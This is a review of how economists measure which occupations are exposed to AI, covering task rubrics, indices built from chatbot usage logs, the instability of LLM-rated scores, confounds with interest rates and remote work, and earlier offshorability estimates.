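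*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality is equal if whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a language model had helped. Labellers have to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model of the time. The model can take in 2,000 words of text and has no information about the past year unless the worker supplies it. The worker has no physical tools except those mentioned in the task and those that plug into a laptop.

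The labeller then puts the task in one of four classes:

| Class | Test | Score | An example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The language model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task requires a high degree of human interaction | 0 | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The language model alone can at least halve the time at equal quality | 1 | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
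| E2, exposure through software | The language model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would | d | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3, exposure through images | The language model together with a system that can view, caption and create images significantly reduces the time | d | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 with E2 in all their analyses. The weight d is the credit for a speed-up that needs more than the language model itself. They call the index α when d is 0, β when d is ½ and ζ when d is 1, and they prefer β.

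A score of 1 depends on how much time AI saves a worker, not on whether AI can do the task alone. Eloundou and colleagues say that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. They admit that the 50% threshold for time saved is somewhat arbitrary, and say they chose it partly because labellers could easily interpret it. When they tried the rubric themselves, however, the tasks that passed were usually ones where AI could do the core part or nearly all of the work.

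#### Who did the labelling

An early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 applied the rubric to all 19,265 pairs of task and occupation. People applied it to the 2,087 detailed work activities and some of the tasks. The researchers labelled the activities that clearly needed a lot of physical effort or manual dexterity, and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest.

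The contractors mostly didn't know which occupation an activity came from, which matters for separating physical from cognitive work. For example, the O\*NET activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes customers' cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails an order confirmation. A single label is bound to be wrong for one of them. Eloundou and colleagues noticed this and collected extra labels for specific occupations where the judges disagreed strongly.

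#### How the rubric treats the three kinds of work

Embodied tasks mostly fall into E0, because a language model cannot do physical work. Labellers are told that the repair example belongs there because more than half of the task needs hands "or other embodiment". Presumably a task that is only one-third physical could still count as exposed, because AI might halve the total time by speeding up the rest.

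The rubric treats interpersonal tasks inconsistently. It rates any task that needs a high degree of human interaction E0, with in-person demonstrations as the example, but it rates negotiating a contract E2, even though negotiation also requires interaction. Its explanation is that each side could write down its point of view and let a language model resolve the dispute, provided that enough people agreed to work that way. This describes a new way of reaching agreements more than a negotiator working twice as fast. A negotiation would also fail the equal-quality condition if the other side cared about dealing with a person, and the rating includes no evidence about whether they would.

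Accountability is the most awkward of the three. The rubric puts an allergist's prescription of antihistamines in E2 because a language model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and notes, but a person still has to make the final decision. So some tasks get half credit because someone has to build the software, and others because someone has to take responsibility. Building the software doesn't remove the need for someone to take responsibility, yet raising d to 1 gives both kinds of task full credit. The labels aren't consistent either. Authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information involve similar work and responsibility, but they are in E1 and get full credit.

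Eloundou and colleagues report that both people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble judging tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits. The judges also had trouble with decisions and counselling, where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy.

#### From task scores to an occupation score

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores:

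occupation score = Σ (task's weight × task's score), with weights that add up to 1

Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Mouchel and colleagues use estimated shares of working time, which make the calculation easier to follow. Take a job in which 40% of the time goes to E1 tasks, 30% to E2 tasks and 30% to E0 tasks. Its score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × d + 0.3 × 0, or 0.4 + 0.3d:

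| Credit for E2 and E3 (d) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| ½ | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

The job and AI capabilities are the same in every row. A researcher who counts occupations above 0.5 as "highly exposed" would exclude this one at d = 0 and include it in the other two cases.

The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. A job with ten core tasks, four in E1, three in E2 and three in E0, scores 0.55 when d is one half. Supplemental tasks get half the weight of core tasks. If the three E0 tasks are site inspections that O\*NET labels supplemental, as it does for civil engineering technicians, the E1 tasks have 8 of the 17 units of weight and the E2 tasks have 6, so the score rises to (8 + 3) / 17, or about 0.65.

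Averaging can also give very different jobs the same score. With d at one half, an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores 0.5, and so does one that is half E1 and half E0. The first might be all desk work that needs better software before AI can help, while the second might be half desk work and half bricklaying. Finding out whether the cognitive part of a job can be separated from the rest requires the distribution of its task scores, but most published uses of the index report only the average.

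The choice of d greatly changes how much of the US workforce counts as exposed. Eloundou and colleagues find that about 3% of workers are in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed when d is 0, about 19% when it is 0.5, and up to 49% when it is 1. Mouchel and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4's labels and their own estimates of working time. At the same three values of d, they found 5.5 million, 36.2 million and 74.1 million workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count rises this much because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3 and only 13.5% in E1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right value of d, because d expresses how much unrealised potential ought to count as exposure today.

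That seems right for any given date, but the E2 class was also a prediction that researchers can check. In 2023, labellers mostly had to imagine a language model that searched the web or worked through a company's documents. Much of this software now exists, so a labeller today should move some of those tasks to E1.

#### The 2026 rewrite of the rubric

Mouchel and colleagues (2026) used seven openly available language models to label tasks. The labels are based on a current AI that can plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no robotic body or special access to company systems. E0 now explicitly includes tasks that are mainly physical or that mainly depend on being there in person.

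They also changed how a model labels a task. The model first splits the task into two to five parts, then labels it by the part that takes up most of the time, which they call the time bottleneck. A doctor's examination of a child no longer counts as exposed just because AI could write the notes afterwards. In the version also adjusted to match Claude usage, exposure scores fell from 0.48 under the 2023 labels to 0.05 for general paediatricians and rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals. The rubric, the models and the adjustment all changed at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the bottleneck rule, but the scores moved in the direction one would expect from it.

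Two of the six work-context answers that the models saw relate to work that the 2023 rubric handles poorly: how often people in the occupation have face-to-face discussions, and how responsible they are for the health and safety of others. These answers give the models background on interpersonal work and accountability when they score, but no rule sets how much either should lower a score, so the effect depends on how each model weighs them.

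Shao and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2025, asking workers to rate how much they would like AI to automate each of 844 O\*NET tasks. AI experts separately rated the same tasks on a "Human Agency Scale", which measures how much human involvement a task needs when AI could also do it. In principle, raters could use such a scale to record that a prescription needs a doctor's decision for reasons other than missing software.

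### Anthropic and Microsoft: counting what people use AI for

Researchers can also build an index from logs of AI use instead of judges' ratings. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model match millions of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks, then scored each occupation by the fraction of its tasks that appeared in the conversations.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built a more selective measure on the same logs, called observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues write the score for a single task as three factors multiplied together:

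observed exposure of a task = [at least 100 work-related uses] × [2023 rubric score of at least 0.5] × automation factor

Each factor in square brackets is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The work-related uses come from Claude's chat product and from companies that run Claude inside their own software. 100 of these uses make up about 0.0025% of the traffic. The automation factor runs from 0.5, when people only use Claude to help them, to 1, when Claude does the task by itself. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each one takes.

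The job from the earlier example, which scored 0.55, might look like this:

- People use Claude for half of the E1 work, always as a helper. This is 20% of their time at a factor of 0.5, which adds 0.10.
- They have handed a third of the E2 work over to Claude entirely. This is 10% of their time at a factor of 1, which adds another 0.10.
- They also use Claude for some of the E0 work, which adds nothing, however much they use it.

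Observed exposure is therefore 0.20. Such figures differ widely in practice. For computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 rubric gives 94%, while observed exposure is 33%.

Because of the second factor in the formula, the measure depends on the 2023 labels as well as on how people use Claude. If labellers put a task in E0 because it needed hands or a lot of human contact, its observed exposure is zero however much people use Claude for it. The filter currently removes little, because such tasks account for only 3% of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory observed. But if people began to use Claude heavily for something like counselling, and its old label was E0, the index would miss a change that forecasters would want to know about. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the labels reflect the language models of early 2023 and could be updated.

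Physical work has little or no observed exposure, mostly because people don't use chatbots to do it. About 30% of US workers score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders. The exposure of interpersonal work depends on the medium, and the measure treats on-screen conversation like other cognitive work. Customer service representatives are the second most exposed occupation because companies now use Claude to answer customers, but representing a client in court is still not covered.

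Tasks with an accountability role can also score zero, but the reason can't be determined from the logs. Massenkoff and McCrory use the drug refills as their example of a gap: the task gets full marks on the rubric, but they have never observed Claude doing it. They suggest that legal constraints, special software and the need for human checks hold back use in general. For drug refills, the law may require a pharmacist, pharmacies may use other AI products, the task may fall short of 100 uses, or nobody may have tried it.

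Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft matched conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's chatbot, to 332 broader O\*NET activities. They scored each activity that appeared in more than 0.05% of the data by combining how often the AI completed the work with how much of the activity it covered. They then averaged these scores across each occupation's activities, weighted by importance and relevance.

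One index built from chatbot conversations classifies each conversation twice, by what the user is trying to do and by what the AI does. If someone asks how to fix a leaking pipe, the user's goal is a repair and the AI's action is giving advice. The index can therefore count physical work as something AI assists without implying that AI can do it. It also counts advising and teaching, which many people would call interpersonal, as things AI does. Neither classification records who is responsible if the repair fails.

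Putka and colleagues point out that usage indices cover only a narrow range of AI use at work because they rely on data from chat products. Claude's and Copilot's logs don't record, for example, an insurer processing claims with its own system or a law firm using a specialised legal product.

### The indices that O\*NET's reviewers propose

Putka and colleagues recommend that the O\*NET programme consider publishing its own indices, and they outline 16 of them:

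| Indices | What they would rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Whether AI has the knowledge and skills that an occupation requires, and whether the software and advertised skills in an occupation involve AI |
| 5–8 | Whether AI can automate, and whether it can augment, each task and the occupation's tasks taken together |
| 9–12 | The same for contextual performance, meaning behaviour outside the listed tasks, such as helping colleagues |
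| 13–16 | The same for the job as a whole, once from O\*NET's descriptions and once from individual job adverts |

Several proposed indices would rate each occupation as a whole, as Frey and Osborne did, so that the judge could consider how tasks depend on one another. The judges would be several language models, each run more than once, with the results averaged. Putka and colleagues reason that people who know a job well seldom know enough about AI to rate it, and people who know AI well seldom know enough about the job, whereas a language model can have both kinds of knowledge. The ILO is warier of using language models as judges, because they may overestimate their own abilities or understate the physical effort and judgement that tasks require.

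Indices 9 to 12 would measure interpersonal work more explicitly than any index since Frey and Osborne's. However, O\*NET has no list of contextual behaviour, so a language model would have to write one for each occupation, which the same model or others would then rate. An invented list of helpful things that nurses do is a weak basis for a claim about how much of nursing AI can take over. Physical work would have no index of its own. It would enter only through the tasks, because indices 1 to 4 cover knowledge and skills but leave out O\*NET's abilities, which include steady hands and physical strength.

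Putka and colleagues define augmentation as AI that assists people who remain fully responsible for decisions, and automation as AI that acts without human approval. Under these definitions, an AI system that designed a bridge from start to finish would still only be augmenting the engineer if she had to approve the design, even if her approval took five minutes.

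## Do exposure indices measure AI, or only how cognitive a job is?

Economists mostly use exposure indices to look for effects of AI on jobs. They sort occupations by score and check whether the high-scoring ones did worse once chatbots had spread. This works only if the score reflects something about AI. If it mostly reflects how much of a job happens at a desk, then anything else that hurt desk jobs at the same time, such as higher interest rates, will look like an effect of AI.

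### Correlation with cognitive work

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three exposure indices across 773 occupations: the abilities index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' index, and Webb's patent index. Rai also scored each occupation's cognitive and manual content without reference to AI. The Felten index correlates at 0.85 with cognitive content and −0.91 with manual content, and the Eloundou index at 0.70 and −0.83. The two indices correlate at 0.86 with each other. Webb's index barely correlates with either of them, and only weakly with cognitive content (0.13).

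Wages give a second test. Occupations that score highly on the Felten and Eloundou indices pay better, but Rai finds that among occupations with the same cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less. Adjusting for how routine the work is makes little difference. Rai also finds that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among the ten AI applications in the Felten index. Image recognition and translation, for example, apparently expose nearly the same occupations, even though the index is supposed to track particular AI abilities.

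The correlations alone don't show that the indices are wrong. Language models do cognitive work, so even a perfect index of exposure to them would correlate with cognitive content, just as an index of exposure to tractors would correlate with working outdoors. A correlation of 0.70 also means that cognitive content accounts for only about half of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores. The other half could be real information about AI or noise, and Rai's test doesn't distinguish between them. The test also doesn't show that Webb's patent index is right. That index might differ from the others because it captures AI better or because patent titles are a poor guide to what AI does, and Rai says its validity is untested.

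A more direct test is to remove physical work and see whether the indices still agree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) made this possible with an index of how easily developers could train AI on each O\*NET task by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. The index gives zero to tasks that need a body and rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as how easily someone could verify the result and how cheaply developers could simulate the workplace.

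Over all tasks, the occupation scores correlate at 0.912 with β, the version of Eloundou and colleagues' index that gives half credit for exposure through software. Over the 10,011 tasks that don't need a body, the correlation falls to 0.379. When human labels replace GPT-4's, it falls from 0.854 to −0.102. So most of the agreement came from jobs like dishwashing and stonemasonry, which language models were not expected to do.

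The two indices measure different things, so we should expect them to rank some cognitive work differently. Editors rank high on β because a chatbot can save them a lot of time, and low on trainability because good editing is hard to score automatically. The low correlation is therefore not evidence that β is wrong about editors. But it does show that a correlation of 0.9 between two indices is weak evidence that either measures AI, because any two indices that give physical work a low score will correlate.

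### The model that rates the tasks

Eloundou and colleagues' most widely used labels come from GPT-4, and another language model might have given different ones. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the same rubric to the same tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The two models that agreed least gave the same label to 57% of tasks. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, mean exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%.

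The choice of model also changed the estimated relationship between exposure and employment. With one model's ratings, counties with more exposed workers had significantly lower employment. With another's, they had slightly higher employment, but the difference was not statistically significant. "When the Ruler Is Made of the Thing It Measures", a May 2026 column for the European policy site VoxEU, discusses the study.

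Individual cases suggest that the models disagree about more than AI's technical abilities. The Financial Times newsletter *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Claude also rated managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed because it rated AI as able to supervise people, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Disagreement about managers is to be expected, because the 2023 rubric is inconsistent about interpersonal tasks and each model has to classify managing people without consistent guidance.

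GPT-5's scores are on average about twice GPT-4's, probably in part because newer models have more information about what AI can now do. That would be a reason to trust the higher scores, but Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4, and its scores are the lowest of all. GPT-4's scores match measured AI use most closely, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy if the measure is Anthropic's observed exposure, which depends partly on the 2023 labels.

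The best reply is *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), which had nine language models rate 44 broad activities, such as writing long documents, in each of 25 British occupational groups. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between them. Averaging all nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96.

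This seems to contradict Yin, who told Northwestern that the models' rankings "barely correlate". Part of the explanation is that Henseke and colleagues asked each model for the probability of each exposure class, while the original rubric asks for a single label. When one model used both methods, its two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.57, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models using the same method. Another part is that broad activities are easier to rank. All nine models ranked physical strength and physical stamina in the last two places of the 44, and this agreement raises the correlation without showing much about office work.

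*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, a 2026 study of 750 million Chinese job adverts, points the same way. It used fourteen language models to score work on several dimensions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single model's reliability was 0.92 for embodied manual skill and 0.81 for exposure to language models, but only 0.57 for "human complementarity". Language models can evidently recognise manual work, but they are much less consistent about what people add to work that AI can also do, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

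Averaging more models can't remove an error they all share. Language models learn from much the same text, including a lot of commentary about which jobs AI will change, so they may partly be repeating that commentary. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this.

### Who uses the chatbot

Usage logs might seem to avoid the problem, because they record what people do with AI and not what a model thinks AI could do. However, the people who use a given chatbot are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure the difference with a ratio:

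ψ = occupation's share of the platform's conversations / occupation's share of employment

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude, so ψ, the ratio of the second share to the first, is about 9. Among companies that run Claude in their own software, these occupations' share is 52% and ψ is about 15. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations, so their ψ is about 0.08.

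Yin and Ogut then rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure measure ten times. They kept the 2023 labels, employment data and statistical method the same, and changed only the usage data, which came from several releases of Claude data and from Microsoft's Copilot. The size of the estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. Within Anthropic's data, switching from consumer to company usage reversed the effect's sign in every release, so the choice of customers determined whether AI appeared to raise or lower employment.

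To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's score by ψ. The estimated effect shrank by 42% with Copilot data and by 93% with Claude data, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction also weakened the published link between observed exposure and official job projections, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points of employment growth per standard deviation of exposure.

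This correction may go too far. Programmers may dominate Claude's logs partly because AI does more of their work than of anyone else's, in which case dividing by ψ removes some real exposure along with the bias. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range, which seems reasonable. They also point out that logs show how current users work with AI but little about workers it has replaced, who no longer have conversations to log.

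Observed exposure is also a biased check on the rubric, because it leaves out any task that the 2023 labels rate as unexposed. Those labels can therefore never miss a task with observed use. Mouchel and colleagues show how much this inflates the labels' apparent accuracy. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that a task with observed Claude use scores higher than a task without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 2023 labels reach 0.766 over all tasks but only 0.543 among the tasks they rate as exposed, so within that group they hardly help to predict which tasks people use Claude for. The scores from Mouchel and colleagues' seven models reach 0.64 to 0.67 in the same group, which is better but still not very good.

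For the same reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which studies working conditions in exposed occupations, does not treat a hybrid of rubric scores and platform data as independent evidence of adoption. Surveys of workers avoid both the circularity and the bias towards one company's customers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveys a representative sample of US workers and finds that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in AI use between occupations and tasks. *Beyond Exposure*, which uses a representative survey of German employees, finds only a weak relationship between exposure and use.

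### Credit for software nobody has built

Two economists can agree about what AI can do and still count very different numbers of exposed workers if they choose different values of d, the credit for a speed-up that needs more than the language model itself. Mouchel and colleagues repeated their count of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 with their own seven-model index, before and after adjusting it to match Claude use:

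| Credit (d) | GPT-4's labels | Seven models | Seven models, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The adjusted index shows more exposure than GPT-4's labels when d is 0 and less when d is ½ or 1, so whether the 2023 labels overstated exposure depends on d. The adjusted index is less sensitive to d because its models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that d affects, far fewer than GPT-4 did.

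Other choices change the counts about as much. The models behind the counts in the table were given news and research passages, answers about working conditions, and an instruction to label each task by its most time-consuming part. Without this material, the same seven models with d at ½ put 69.0 million workers above 0.5, or 49.9 million after the adjustment to Claude use. The same models and definition of exposure can therefore give four different figures between 30 million and 69 million.

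The ranking of occupations is also more stable than the counts. The rank correlation between the adjusted index and GPT-4's labels is 0.92 when d is ½ or more, but it drops to 0.54 when d is 0 and only direct exposure is included.

Besides comparing their index with Claude use, Mouchel and colleagues tested how well it separates physical from non-physical O\*NET tasks. They used the classification by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, who had labeled the tasks with GPT-5 and checked the results against people's judgments. The AUC, here the probability that a non-physical task scores higher than a physical one, is 0.815 for the 2023 labels and between 0.866 and 0.915 for the four versions of the new index.

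Some of that advantage comes from finer scores, because the 2023 labels allow only three values, which produces many ties. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded their scores to the same three values, three versions still did better than the 2023 labels (0.827 to 0.890). The version with both the extra material and the adjustment to Claude use did worse than the 2023 labels (0.767), because the adjustment had pushed many non-physical tasks down to zero. The versions without the extra material separated physical work best, so the added passages and instructions mainly lowered the scores without improving the sorting.

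Mouchel and colleagues treat a good separation of physical from non-physical work as a sign that an index is valid, while Rai treats a strong correlation with cognitive content as a sign that it isn't measuring AI. These are nearly the same property, and whether it is desirable depends on how the index is used. It helps a forecaster who wants to mark off cognitive work, but it is a problem for someone estimating AI's effect on employment, who needs to distinguish AI from everything else that happened to cognitive jobs.

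### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

If exposure scores mostly pick out cognitive jobs, high-scoring jobs should suffer from shocks unrelated to AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a pattern like this in monthly US unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. They calculated unemployment risk, roughly the chance that a worker in an occupation claims unemployment benefits in a given month. This risk is normally much lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. The risk in exposed occupations was already rising when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it levelled off afterwards.

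Interest rates fit the timing better, since the US central bank began raising them in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues left rates out of their model, exposed jobs seemed to suffer a large and highly statistically significant setback after ChatGPT's release. When they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the setback was no longer significant. They don't claim that rates caused it, and they suggest other possible causes, including the end of a pandemic hiring boom in technology. They found the same pattern with other exposure indices, including one based on Claude use, as one would expect if the indices all identify much the same jobs.

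Frank and colleagues' unemployment insurance records miss many people who have never had a job, because they often can't claim. This omission matters because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find the damage among workers aged 22 to 25, and Frank and colleagues report that it occurs through reduced hiring. The newest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* estimates that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is about 19% lower than it would otherwise be, and the gap remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work. Because their insurance records miss many new entrants, Frank and colleagues also looked at LinkedIn profiles, and found that the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT. This is strong evidence against using ChatGPT's release date as the moment AI arrived,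 but much weaker evidence against an effect on young workers that has grown since.

In British job adverts, the effects of remote work can easily be mistaken for those of AI. Henseke and colleagues found that, after 2022, new adverts fell more in exposed occupations, whichever of nine models' exposure ratings they used. When they allowed jobs that people can do from home to follow their own trend, seven of the nine estimates became significantly positive, the other two were slightly negative, and the average was indistinguishable from zero.

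### Uses that survive the criticism

The indices are still useful for ranking broad groups of occupations. Economists who use them this way can control for cognitive content, as Rai advises, and repeat the analysis with several models' ratings, as Henseke and colleagues did. Counts of exposed workers are much less reliable. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin argues for keeping the measures but publishing a range. The figures are also easy to confuse. Yin's article gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure, but those figures are the average exposure.

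Old scores also need replacing. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2023 scores as measuring what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly speed up, and warns that people who reuse the scores often leave out that limit. Cohere, an AI company that summarised the paper, reports in *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) that one index puts today's AI about 26 percentage points ahead of the model behind those scores. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that they can rerun it as AI changes, which would let a forecaster see which tasks' scores have changed and when.

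The indices separate cognitive from physical work fairly well. The three language models that Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared agreed on whether a task needs a body for about 94% to 95% of tasks. The main model rated 56% of tasks as not needing one. For Epoch AI, however, GPT-4o had labelled only 34% of O\*NET tasks as feasible to do remotely. Some of that gap must come from differences between the models, but much of it probably comes from differences in wording, since a task such as interviewing a witness takes very little physical effort but may still need someone in the room.

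## How much does screen-based work depend on presence and human contact?

A detective could interview a witness by video, or by email if the questions were simple enough, but most detectives would rather be in the room. Whether they need to be there depends on what the interview is for. If the witness noted down a number plate, the detective needs only that information, and any channel that carries text will do. If the witness is afraid of the suspect, the detective has to win some trust first, and who is asking may matter a good deal. A witness who has just seen a friend killed may need somebody to sit with them, in which case being in the room is itself the help.

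Interpersonal work includes exchanging information, winning trust or agreement, and giving care or company. One way to tell these apart is to imagine that the other person later learns they were dealing with a machine. A number plate that a witness reported is still as useful as before, but a frightened witness may feel tricked and withdraw their statement, and a grieving one may feel that nobody came.

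Most real tasks combine conveying information with human contact. On a sales call, the seller gives prices and delivery dates but also tries to be believed. The news in a dismissal meeting would fit in a text message, but the manager usually also wants a signature on a severance agreement, and the employee would like the decency of being told in person. A hospice visitor may spend an hour with a patient and convey almost no information.

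Remote work removes physical presence but still relies on a human worker, so studying it can show which tasks must be done in person. Finding out which tasks need a human at all requires evidence from trials in which AI does the selling, persuading or counselling.

### Which work stayed remote

The pandemic was a large-scale test of how much work requires presence. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag which of nearly 600 million job adverts from five English-speaking countries offer at least one remote day a week. Between 2019 and mid-2026, the share of such adverts rose from about 3.5% to 9–10% in the US and from about 2% to nearly 17% in the UK. Neither share shows any real sign of falling.

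These shares include hybrid jobs, yet they are well below the 37% of US jobs that Dingel and Neiman thought people could do entirely from home. Part of the reason is that some employers allow remote work without advertising it. Hansen and colleagues cite survey evidence that a quarter of full US workdays in 2025 took place at home or elsewhere away from the workplace.

Whether a job can be done from home is only a loose guide to whether employers offer remote work. Among occupations that Dingel and Neiman classed as suitable for home working, the share of US job adverts offering remote days in 2025 ranged from 0.05% to 59%, with a mean of 16%. Among the unsuitable ones, it ranged from 0 to 38%, with a mean of 4%. Kindergarten teachers count as suitable because they can teach a class by video, but their adverts are among the least likely to offer remote days. Hansen and colleagues report,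 anecdotally, that teaching by video exhausted teachers and that schools dropped it as soon as they could. Travel agents count as unsuitable, yet about one in three of their adverts offers remote work.

Employers also differ in how much presence they require for the same kind of job. In 2022, Boeing and Lockheed Martin each offered remote days in roughly half of their adverts for managers. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered them in nearly all and Boeing in about a tenth. Managing people is very unlikely to have become that different at the two firms, so some of the apparent need for presence must be company preference, which a forecaster can't infer from a list of tasks.

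Hybrid workers typically come into the office from Tuesday to Thursday for meetings, mentoring and client lunches, and keep Monday and Friday for work that needs concentration, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). So when people have some choice, they save interpersonal work for when they are together. But phone-based sales and customer support, which consist almost entirely of talking to people, are among the jobs that companies most often make fully remote, and some counselling and routine medical consultations have also moved online.

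### Engineers who stopped sitting together

Software engineering ought to be the easiest case, because the whole product is on a screen. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) followed engineers at a large online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some worked in the same building as all their teammates, while others had teammates in a second building ten minutes' walk away.

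At this firm, colleagues must review code in written comments before it goes live. Engineers who sat with their whole team received 1.92 more comments per program (23.9%) than engineers on split teams. When the offices closed and everybody was equally far apart, the gap shrank by 1.47 comments, or 18.3% of the usual number. A disproportionate share of the lost comments were helpful ones.

Reviewers typed their comments into the same system before and after, so the information could be conveyed on screen. But engineers who sat together asked their reviewers more follow-up questions and went to a wider range of colleagues. Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as living several states apart. When a team took on one distant member, feedback dropped sharply even between colleagues who still sat together, apparently because the team moved its meetings online.

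Code quality followed the same pattern. After the firm told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teams sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than engineers on scattered teams. The gains were about twice as large for younger and newer engineers. But experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near the people they were helping.

Presence makes human engineers better at screen-based work, especially while they are learning it, but that doesn't mean the work itself requires presence. Distance made people less willing to ask one another for help, but an engineer can ask a coding system many follow-up questions at any hour without bothering anybody, so an AI system may not need to be near the team.

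Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Because the two groups of occupations overlap heavily, some of the harm that studies of AI exposure attribute to AI may come from junior staff working remotely.

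Some researchers treat remote work as a warning sign for automation. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) quotes Frey and Osborne, who built the 2013 index, as writing in 2024 that AI can potentially automate tasks that people can do remotely. Schubert finds that the firms most exposed to generative AI cut remote hiring by about 19% after ChatGPT's release, compared with a matched group of other firms. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* presents this as AI taking over remote jobs. Schubert's model emphasizes instead that AI leaves people with the decisions, which they make better with a manager nearby, so the remaining work moves back to the office. Data from job adverts can't really distinguish these explanations, and both may be true.

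### Blinder's list of jobs that could go abroad

In 2007, the threat to American desk jobs was a worker in India or China with a good internet connection. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, asked of 817 US occupations almost exactly what people now ask about remote-feasible work: could someone deliver the service electronically, over a long distance, with little or no loss of quality? He called services that pass this test "impersonal" and the rest "personal", though he stressed that the difference is one of degree. He then sorted the occupations by where the worker has to be:

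| Where the worker has to be | Examples | US workers, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Programmers, actuaries, data entry keyers | 8.2 million |
| With a work unit that could move abroad | Most factory workers, credit analysts | 20.7 million |
| With a work unit that has to be in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
| At a particular US location | Nurses, taxi drivers, college professors | 92.6 million |

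The top two rows contain 22% of the workers, and the top three contain 29%. Blinder published this range for the share of jobs that were potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two. He did not estimate how many would actually be offshored.

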